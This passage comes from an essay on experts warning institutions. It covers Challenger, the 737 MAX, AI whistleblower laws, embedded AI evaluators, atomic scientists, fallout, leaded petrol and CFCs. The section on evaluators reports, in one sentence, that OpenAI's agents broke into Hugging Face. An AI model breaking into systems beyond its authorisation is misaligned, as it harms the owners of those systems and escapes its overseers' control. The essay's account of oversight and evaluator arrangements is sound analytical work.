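When the call resumed, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. McDonald kept arguing for a delay after the call ended, until NASA's managers told him that it was not his concern. Mulloy and Reinartz then telephoned Aldrich about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the O-rings. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director that Thiokol had raised a concern and that it had been resolved. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all told the commission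 that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections before the launch. The launch director was sure that he would have stopped the launch if he had known, though he said this with the benefit of hindsight.

Another contractor's warning failed because of its wording. Rockwell, which built the orbiter that carried the crew, was worried about ice on the launch pad. The president of its space transportation division believed the company had told NASA it was unsafe to fly. But his managers had said that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly", and NASA's officials did not take this as an objection. The ice did not cause the accident.

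*Challenger* took off at 11:38 a.m. in 36°F air, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch, according to an extract from the official findings published in the Los Angeles Times (1986). A joint in the right booster leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight.

### Pressure or gradual acceptance

The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its recommendation at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarises the charge against the managers as failing to prevent a predictable accident. The speed of Lund's reversal supports the commission's conclusion, and Boisjoly felt that management was under a lot of pressure to launch. Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, but he had an obvious reason to say so.

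The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that the managers had mostly followed the rules and sincerely believed the joint was safe. Each time engineers found unexpected damage, they studied it and judged that the joint could tolerate it. When the next flight came back safely, they treated that much damage as normal. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* applies her conclusions to the teleconference.

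The measurements fit her account. The original designers had expected no erosion of the O-rings. By 1984, NASA accepted erosion of up to 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a test. That left a margin of about 5 per cent. In April 1985, a ring in a different type of joint lost 0.171 inches, and NASA continued the flights.

Vaughan's account explains the years before the launch better than pressure alone does, because the engineers had accepted the damage too. Even McDonald had signed a letter in December asking NASA to close the problem. Her account is less convincing about the last evening, when the managers overruled a recommendation that no engineer in the room had opposed. Both explanations are probably partly right. Two dozen successful flights had made the managers confident enough to dismiss a new doubt, and an impatient customer gave them a reason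 to do it that night. The two problems need different remedies, protection for engineers under pressure and outside review for teams that have grown used to a fault.

### The flights missing from the charts

The managers compared only the flights with damage, which had flown at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. They left out the 17 undamaged flights, all of them at 66°F or above. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, blamed the engineers. He argued that none of their 13 charts plotted damage against temperature, and that if the engineers had shown a single graph of every flight, nobody would have dared to launch.

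Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), writing with Boisjoly, replied that the engineers could not have drawn this graph because they knew the O-ring temperature for only two of the flights. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures in September 1985, along with much other data, and received none of it. The reply also accuses Tufte of mixing air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, and of plotting total damage when the engineers' main fear was that gas would get past a ring that had not sealed.

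The engineers had better evidence for this fear than their charts showed. Thompson had squeezed an O-ring between two plates and then moved the plates slightly apart. At 100°F the ring kept touching both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F for more than ten minutes. But rings had also held in ground firings at 47°F to 50°F, which made it harder to argue for a limit of 53°F. According to Robison and colleagues, the engineers wanted no flights at any temperature until the joint was fixed, but they had lost that argument in August and argued for the limit as a fallback.

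Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the point about the missing data is a good answer to Tufte. The complaint about mixed temperatures matters less, because the pattern appears in air temperatures alone. Every launch below 61°F had damage, compared with four of the 21 at or above it. Anyone with the launch records could have found this pattern, but neither NASA nor Thiokol had looked for it.

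### The Boeing 737 MAX

The engineers who warned NASA worked for a different organisation, but in American aviation an engineer employed by the manufacturer may also act for the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's engineers to approve work on its behalf. They know the design well, but the manufacturer pays and promotes them.

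Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could trigger it. In 2015 a Boeing engineer who also acted for the FAA asked colleagues whether this made the aircraft vulnerable, but Boeing kept the design. The company assumed pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds, though one of its test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator in 2012. A House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing engineers authorised to act for the FAA had raised several concerns inside the company that never reached the agency.

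The FAA missed some warnings about the 737 MAX because of delegation, but it also failed to act on one from its own staff. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing another 157 people, and regulators around the world then grounded the aircraft.

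In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised engineers who replied said they had perceived potential undue pressure. In December 2020, Congress gave these engineers direct access to FAA advisers and made it possible to fine managers who interfere with their work.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Engineers at American AI companies have no equivalent of the FAA to warn, because no federal agency has to certify a model before its release. Some also could not easily speak out after leaving. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused anyway, expecting to give up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth.

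Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and that he had not known about the clause, although his signature was on company documents that allowed OpenAI to take shares back. OpenAI's leverage had depended on secrecy, and within days of the policy becoming public, the company released former employees from the promise.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. "AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", they wrote (CNBC, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). They wanted companies to stop punishing criticism about risks and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body of experts.

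The letter also asked companies not to retaliate against people who went public after the other routes had failed. This is the hardest request for a company to accept, because among thousands of employees there will usually be someone who sincerely believes in a danger that doesn't exist and who may reveal real secrets in describing it. The signers partly addressed this concern by making publicity the last resort, and they did not ask for the power to stop a release.

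### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, turned part of this request into law. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would go further. The Senate referred it to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions, an early stage in the process.

| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors generally |
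| What they can report | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act | Dangers to public safety, health or national security; security flaws; breaches of federal law |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can act on it | Regulators, the US attorney general, Congress and managers |

SB 53's special protections leave out many of the people who might notice a fault. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who resigned in September 2026, worked on training models rather than safety, so he might not have qualified. The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

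The act's most useful provision may be its requirement that large companies offer an anonymous channel for internal reports, update the person who used it every month, and brief directors at least every quarter. This gets warnings past middle managers who might have dropped them. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

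Neither measure specifically protects an employee who goes to the press. California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, but the act gives no official the power to block a model.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Laws like these depend on an employee who is willing to complain. Since October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also brought in outsiders to look for problems themselves. The companies gave them very different terms:

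| Evaluator | Company | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Roughly what internal risk staff see, except customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture | Its own assessments, without approval but with narrow redactions |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Material for limited reviews | Findings that Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
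| METR | OpenAI | Records and saved versions of a model from one very large training run | Its findings, with redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Selected models and the tests of their alignment | Findings, except on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings; its main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

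None of these evaluators can stop a release. Anthropic compares METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank regulator can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its criticism.

METR is a non-profit that studies whether people could lose control of AI. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR's six staff at Anthropic have company computers and office space. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. If METR thinks a redaction is unjustified, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted text. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team cannot share what it learns even with METR colleagues who work with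 Anthropic on other projects.

OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November. Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access, but the terms fall well short of that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety group, as saying that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI decides in advance which employees Apollo, one of the evaluators, may interview. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An engineer who isn't on OpenAI's list, and whose manager has dismissed a warning, therefore couldn't discuss it in depth with Apollo without OpenAI being told first.

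OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. It gives the evaluators material that outsiders rarely see, including source code and unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The post also points out that none of the four firms is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

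Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can, in many cases, approve each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms support much of the criticism. Outsiders also have limited time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, outside investigators had only six days on site. They had so many records to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo will have four months and Transluce six weeks. A permanent team could follow up more leads, though after a few years it might get used to the company's problems, as Marshall's managers did with the O-rings.

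Evaluators also need employees willing to talk to them. In early October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that the company had told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of its intellectual property.

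Neither OpenAI nor the three safety researchers it fired have published enough for outsiders to tell who is right. The researchers warned that their dismissals had already made former colleagues more reluctant to speak freely. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, even though talking to METR was his job.

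## Taking the evidence to the public and the legislature

When an organisation ignores its own engineers, they can take the evidence to people who have power over it. A legislature can reorganise a department or ban a company's product, so an expert who persuades enough voters may not need to persuade the department or the company. Women's clubs, trade unions and parents have votes and time, but they usually care about only part of the problem. Experts who want their help therefore have to shorten the message. For example, a physicist who would discuss doses and error margins with a colleague tells a parent that there is radioactive strontium in children's teeth.

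The other side can also go public, and it can usually find scientists who disagree. When experts contradict each other, legislators can vote as they like. *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb*, a 1962 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gave the disagreement between Hans Bethe and Edward Teller over a nuclear test ban as the classic example. It described such scientific opinions as honest but often based on political judgement.

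### The May-Johnson bill

In autumn 1945 Congress had to decide who would run atomic energy in peacetime. The War Department had drafted a bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced on 3 October with President Truman's support. It proposed a commission of military and civilian experts to control all nuclear work. Anyone who broke its secrecy rules could go to prison for up to ten years, according to Garisto's *December 1945* (2021).

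Representative Andrew May allowed one day of hearings on the May-Johnson atomic energy bill. General Groves, Vannevar Bush and James Conant spoke for it, and Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence signed a letter urging Congress to pass it quickly. Many younger scientists feared that it would put even university research under military secrecy. They were better placed to object than Leo Szilard had been that summer, when an official filed his petition to Truman as secret, because the public now knew about the bomb and the project had gathered its scientists into a few large laboratories whose staffs could easily contact one another.

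The House committee gave way and held a second day of hearings on 18 October, at which Szilard testified. By the end of the month, scientists at the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. They soon opened a small office there for their new Federation of Atomic Scientists. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some scientists even talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown. The League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions, took the scientists' side, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

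The campaign's slogan was "NO SECRET; NO DEFENSE; WORLD CONTROL!" It meant that other countries could work out how to make a bomb, that nothing could stop one, and that only an international body could keep people safe. The bill was about which Americans would run the laboratories. The slogan had little to do with that, but it gave people who knew no physics a reason to care.

Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. An aide had told him that it neglected peaceful research. The scientists had also pointed out that neither the commission nor its administrator would answer to the president, which gave any president a good reason to dislike the bill. Even so, the scientists were probably decisive. In early October the president, the Army and the most famous physicists in the country all wanted the bill to pass quickly, and without a public fight few members of Congress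 would have had a reason to look at it closely.

The scientists also found a politician who could gain from the issue. Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, became chairman of a special committee on atomic energy, which met almost daily for five months. On 20 December 1945 he introduced a bill that gave control to civilians and encouraged scientists to share information. Congress changed the bill heavily before Truman signed it on 1 August 1946.

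| | May-Johnson bill | McMahon's first bill | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs atomic energy | A commission and an administrator; officers could serve | Full-time civilian commissioners | Five full-time commissioners; a military committee can take disputes to the president |
| Secrecy | The commission makes the rules | Officials release information as freely as they can | All data on making weapons are secret until the commission releases them |
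| Heaviest penalty for breaking secrecy | Ten years in prison | None of its own | Death |

In February 1946 Groves leaked to the press that a Soviet spy ring had been operating in Canada, according to *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013). He was not very worried about the ring, but the news badly hurt the campaign against secrecy. In April the Senate committee added the category of "restricted data" to the atomic energy bill, and in June the House added the death penalty for breaking the secrecy rules. The final text, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, allows execution only if a jury recommends it and the offender meant to injure the United States.

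Wellerstein thinks the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was much worse on secrecy than the May-Johnson bill, which would have treated nuclear secrets like other military ones. The scientists did not fight the stricter secrecy rules, because their movement had lost momentum and they wanted any law that kept the military from running everything. Public campaigns often lose momentum this way, since volunteers go back to their jobs while the military's lawyers keep working on the bill.

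The Act later hurt the scientists themselves. It required the FBI to report on "the character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who needed secret data, and in 1954 the commission ended Oppenheimer's access, citing his character and associations. Civilian control of the weapons did not last. Under Truman the commission kept almost the entire stockpile, but from Eisenhower's presidency onwards the military held nearly every weapon, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* from The President and the Bomb.

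### Fallout and children's teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, about twice what its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the announced danger zone. All 23 crew members fell ill. American doctors predicted they would recover within about a month, but one, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September, as Waldman (2026) recounts in *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*.

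Officials had lost some of their credibility on nuclear testing, and independent scientists began to publish their own figures. Joseph Rotblat calculated that the United States had greatly understated the radioactivity its tests released. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal to end testing. *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* (Gronlund, 2023) reports that 2,000 American scientists signed it within two weeks, and that the list later grew to 11,000 names from around the world.

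Scientists on opposite sides could accept similar figures and still disagree. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov estimated in 1958 that each megaton exploded in the air would eventually harm or kill about 10,000 people, mostly through radioactive carbon that lasts for thousands of years. Teller replied to such estimates by comparing the danger of fallout to that of being an ounce overweight. If all 10,000 victims had been among the three billion people then alive, each person's risk would have been about 1 in 300,000 per megaton, which is tiny for an individual even though the total number of victims is large. Sakharov's estimate also assumed that even the smallest dose does some harm, which nobody could prove or disprove.

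In 1960 a Senate subcommittee summoned Pauling and asked whether Communists had helped him. *Containing science*, a study of these disputes, describes how the state questioned the loyalty of scientists who made moral arguments and promoted pronuclear experts to counter scientists who made technical arguments.

The St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information used baby teeth as evidence of nuclear fallout. Doctors, scientists, clergy and other citizens founded the committee in March 1958, and more than half of its 185 charter members were women, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. That August, the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed measuring strontium-90, a product of nuclear explosions, in baby teeth. The body absorbs strontium-90 as if it were calcium, and the amount in a tooth reflects how much was present when the tooth formed. The committee eventually collected about 320,000 teeth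 through schools, churches and dentists. Each child who gave one got a badge reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science".

Harold Rosenthal of Washington University measured the teeth and found that he could predict the result from the strontium in cow's milk. In *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, he gives the values needed to work this out for an incisor:

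tooth level = (0.32 × 1.6 × 0.18 + 0.68 × 1.0 × 0.8) × milk level ≈ 0.64 × milk level

The first product covers the 32 per cent of the crown that forms before birth. The mother's whole diet had about 1.6 times as much strontium per gram of calcium as milk did, but the ratio in the fetus was only 18 per cent of the ratio in her diet. The second product covers the 68 per cent that forms after birth, when a bottle-fed baby lives on milk and its body filters out little of the strontium. About 85 per cent of the total therefore came from the milk the baby drank.

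The levels rose steeply. A picocurie, the unit in the table, is a quantity in which about two atoms decay each minute.

| When the children were born | Strontium-90 in St. Louis incisors (picocuries per gram of calcium) |
|---|---|
| Late 1951 | 0.19 |
| Late 1954 | 0.59 |
| 1956 | 2.19 |
| 1957 | 2.79 |
| 1958 | 3.46 |
| Late 1963 to early 1964 | 10.6 |

The last figure is about 56 times the first, but this rise can't have helped bring about the test ban, though popular accounts often say it did. Children lose their incisors at about six or seven, so the teeth of children born in 1963 fell out around 1970, after the ban. The survey's director, the physician Louise Reiss, published the threefold rise up to 1954 in *Science* in late 1961. In 1963, according to *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021), Rosenthal reported a sevenfold rise up to 1957. The survey also reportedly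 announced a thirty-fold rise that year, which must have relied on more than shed teeth.

The teeth measured the children's exposure, but nobody had shown that it had made them ill. The committee wanted to follow the children's health for 10 to 15 years but never did.

### What brought about the test ban

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had discussed the tooth results with him. In one account, when an adviser told Kennedy that rain brought fallout to the ground, he asked whether there was fallout in the rain outside, then looked out of the window for several minutes without speaking. But according to the History News Network, Kennedy was already seeking a test ban when the tooth results reached Wiesner.

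The order of events suggests that public pressure may help explain why the United States offered a ban on atmospheric tests, but not why the Soviet Union accepted it. President Eisenhower offered the ban in April 1959, when fallout was a major public issue, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, refused. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed an informal moratorium on testing from late 1958 until the Soviet Union ended it in September 1961. When Sakharov objected to the new Soviet tests, Khrushchev said that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to such people. Kennedy and the British prime minister repeated the offer in 1961 and 1962 without success. Khrushchev accepted it in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis had brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war.

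Fallout helps explain why American leaders kept offering a test ban, but the Cuban missile crisis better explains why the Soviet Union finally accepted. Both governments had other motives too. Kennedy hoped a ban would make it harder for more countries to get the bomb, and Khrushchev had split with China, which was close to testing one.

The governments left underground tests out of the treaty mainly because they could not agree on how to check for them. An explosion in the air can be detected from far away, but an underground one can look like an earthquake. The Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviets offered no more than three. The exemption also suited the weapons laboratories, which could keep testing. The United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it, and all the later ones were underground.

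The scientists had more influence on the Senate, which had to approve the treaty. Teller testified against it. Eric Reiss, a physician and Louise Reiss's husband, testified for it and cited the build-up of fallout in people. Barry Commoner, a biologist who helped lead the St. Louis committee, recalled that parents flooded senators with letters and that they "knew how to spell 'strontium 90'". Commoner had an interest in believing that the letters decided the vote, which was not close, at 80 to 19. But the treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate less than a year after the missile crisis, and the letters gave nervous senators a reason to vote for it that didn't depend on trusting the Soviet Union.

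The Pugwash conferences worked more quietly. They grew out of a 1955 manifesto by the philosopher Bertrand Russell, which Albert Einstein signed shortly before he died. From 1957 scientists attended as individuals, although some of them advised their governments. In 1962 American and Soviet participants proposed sealed automatic earthquake detectors, or "black boxes", to check for underground tests, and Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December. But the detectors were meant for a complete ban, and the treaty the governments signed didn't need them. The discussions may have had more influence later. According to von Hippel, a smaller group that grew out of Pugwash helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept limits on missile defence in 1972.

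The treaty reduced fallout, as many parents had wanted. Rosenthal measured a drop in strontium-90 in St. Louis milk from 20 picocuries per gram of calcium in early 1964 to about 9 by 1967. France and China had not signed and kept testing in the air, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty did not slow the arms race, which had been the original concern of most of the scientists. Their simpler message was about fallout, and governments could address that concern by moving the tests underground.

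### Leaded petrol

Scientists who campaign against an industry face an opponent that may know more about its product than any official does. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from "knocking", or burning fuel unevenly. Ethanol also worked, but no company could patent it. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Corporation to sell the lead additive, and the chemical company DuPont manufactured much of it.

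In October 1924 tetraethyl lead, a petrol additive, killed five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey and poisoned more than 30 others. Ethyl, the company that sold it, suspended sales, and in May 1925 the US surgeon general called a conference. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, had warned that lead from exhausts would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, also opposed its use. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, answered that the company would stop selling the additive if anyone could show an actual danger, but should not give up something so useful because of opinions.

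The surgeon general appointed a committee, which had about seven months to do its work. Its researchers examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no clear cases of lead poisoning from petrol. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider use might cause slow harm that such a short study would miss, and it asked for continued research with public money, but Congress did not provide any. For most of the next 40 years, Kehoe's laboratory at the University of Cincinnati did the leading research on the subject, with money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. Kehoe taught that lead occurs naturally in the body and does no harm below a certain level.

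In 1965 Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had run into lead contamination while measuring the age of the Earth, calculated that Americans had about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. This meant Kehoe had been comparing contaminated people with other contaminated people. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman published another study of baby teeth. Children whose teeth contained the most lead scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than those whose teeth contained the least.

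By then the industry had split. Carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet the Clean Air Act of 1970, and lead ruins them, so General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now wanted unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s, and in 1976 a federal court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without proving that anyone had been harmed. The average American's blood lead fell by about 37 per cent between 1976 and 1980. The United States ended sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

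### CFCs and the ozone layer

Midgley also led the team that developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants in 1928. They don't burn or poison people, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that they were too stable. Nothing in the lower air breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from ultraviolet light:

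Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom to react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Less ozone would lead to more skin cancer.

Rowland and Molina held a press conference that September and called for a ban on CFCs in spray cans, although nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Kehoe had made a similar promise in 1925, but this time government agencies paid for much of the research. A 1976 National Academy of Sciences report broadly supported the theory. By then many consumers had switched to pumps and roll-ons, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols.

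CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and foams, and worldwide use began to rise again in the 1980s. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes because they would cost more than CFCs and nobody had to buy them. In May 1985 three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent. In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits. A year later 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

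DuPont still did not accept that it should stop making CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, and nine days later DuPont said it would phase out CFCs. Governments later strengthened the treaty, and rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996.

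### Why CFCs went faster

| | Leaded petrol in 1925 | CFCs from 1974 to 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Deaths in factories, none in the street | None until the Antarctic loss of 1985 |
| Substitutes | Ethanol, which no company could patent | Cheap for spray cans, expensive for refrigerators |
| Producers | One company controlled US sales | A few large chemical companies |
| Who had to prove what | Critics had to prove harm to the public | From 1977 the EPA could act on harm it reasonably expected |
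| Who paid for research | Mostly the industry | Governments and industry |

Visible harm only partly explains why CFCs were restricted and leaded petrol stayed on sale. Workers at several plants had died before the 1925 conference, while the United States banned CFC aerosols seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. The deaths may even have helped Ethyl, because it could prevent more of them by making its factories safer and still sell the same petrol. The ozone hole probably sped up the Montreal talks, although scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it.

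When only a few companies make a product, governments have few companies to regulate, but those companies can easily pay for a laboratory and agree on what to say. How much a producer has to lose seems to matter more than how many producers there are. Ethyl depended on lead, while CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue.

DuPont had no substitutes ready for the main uses of CFCs in 1986, so the motive some writers suggest, profit from substitutes, can't fully explain its support for the treaty. More likely, the company expected American limits anyway, and a treaty would impose them on its European rivals too. The treaty would also create a market for substitutes, since customers would pay extra once they could no longer buy cheap CFCs. Self-interest explains the change of 1986 quite well, but it is less convincing for March 1988, when the company reversed itself within three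 weeks and the main new fact was the NASA panel's report.

The change in the burden of proof probably mattered most. In 1925 a product could stay on sale until somebody proved that it harmed the public, and the seller paid for most of the research that might have proved it. By the late 1970s officials could act against either product if they reasonably expected it to cause harm.

### Haas's epistemic communities

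The political scientist Peter Haas used the ozone talks as a main example of what he called an epistemic community. In a 1992 article he defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want governments to adopt. Leaders who are unsure what to do turn to these professionals for advice. Members take posts in government agencies and international bodies, and countries whose officials listen to them start to adopt similar policies.

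The Montreal Protocol fits this fairly well. Atmospheric scientists in several countries shared a theory, and officials at the EPA and the United Nations Environment Programme used it to argue for cuts. But the political scientist Karen Litfin objected in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that many of the scientists avoided recommending any policy. In her view, the people who mattered were officials who understood the science and chose how to present it. If she is right, others supplied the policy, based on the scientists' shared causal beliefs.

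The atomic scientists of 1945 had a shared aim and a network, but they won from outside the government, with help from women's clubs and unions. Their older colleagues who held official posts opposed them. In the test ban dispute, two groups of experts agreed on most of the physics but wanted opposite policies. Haas's theory suggests that neither group should have had much influence while they opposed each other, and neither had much to do with Khrushchev's change of mind.

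Leaded petrol is the most awkward case for Haas's definition of an epistemic community. Henderson and Hamilton had expertise but no lasting network or research money. Kehoe had both, along with a theory, standards of proof and a policy, and official bodies deferred to him for decades. He and his network therefore met most of the definition. Haas expected a real epistemic community to withdraw from the debate if new evidence undermined its beliefs about causes, whereas an interest group would carry on. Kehoe fails this test because he kept defending leaded petrol after Patterson's results. But officials in 1926 could not have applied the test, because the evidence it required did not exist until 1965.

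## Which conditions separate success from failure

Haas explained experts' influence by what they share with one another. But the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 shared a profession, a committee and a conclusion, and they lost. Google's engineers had less in common in 2018 and got their contract dropped. The experts' circumstances differed too, and six differences recur:

- Own act: the experts could take their main step without anyone's permission.
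- Hard to undo: the authorities could not reverse that step afterwards.
- No law: no specific legal power let the state stop the experts or impose its own choice.
- Strong ally: a group with money, votes or seats in Congress wanted the same thing.
- Scarce: the other side could not easily replace the experts.
- No race: officials were not fighting a major war or racing a rival for the technology.

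The table shows whether each condition was present (1) or absent (0) in ten disputes. "Success" means that the government or company ended up doing broadly what the experts wanted, whether or not the experts caused it.

| Cases | Own act | Hard to undo | No law | Strong ally | Scarce | No race | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing on cryptography, 1976–82 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
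| PGP, 1991–96 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Civilian control of atomic energy, 1945–46; key escrow, 1993–98 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Google staff and Project Maven, 2018 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Missile defence, 1967–72 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Key length of the Data Encryption Standard, 1976 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| *Challenger* launch, 1986 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
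| Chicago scientists, 1945; hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Some of these codings are debatable. The Cold War counts as a race for missile defence but not for cryptography, because nobody was competing with the Soviet Union to publish ciphers. PGP is coded as having no strong ally because the software companies were lobbying for their own products. Some officials were already talking about an AI race with China in 2018, but that talk seems to have had little effect on Google's decision.

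### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The table is a truth table, the basic tool of qualitative comparative analysis (QCA). The sociologist Charles Ragin introduced the method in 1987 for studies with too many cases to keep in mind but too few for ordinary statistics. *Qualitative Comparative Analysis for Qualitative Field Research* (Rubinson and Ragin, 2025) suggests using it for about 10 to 50 cases.

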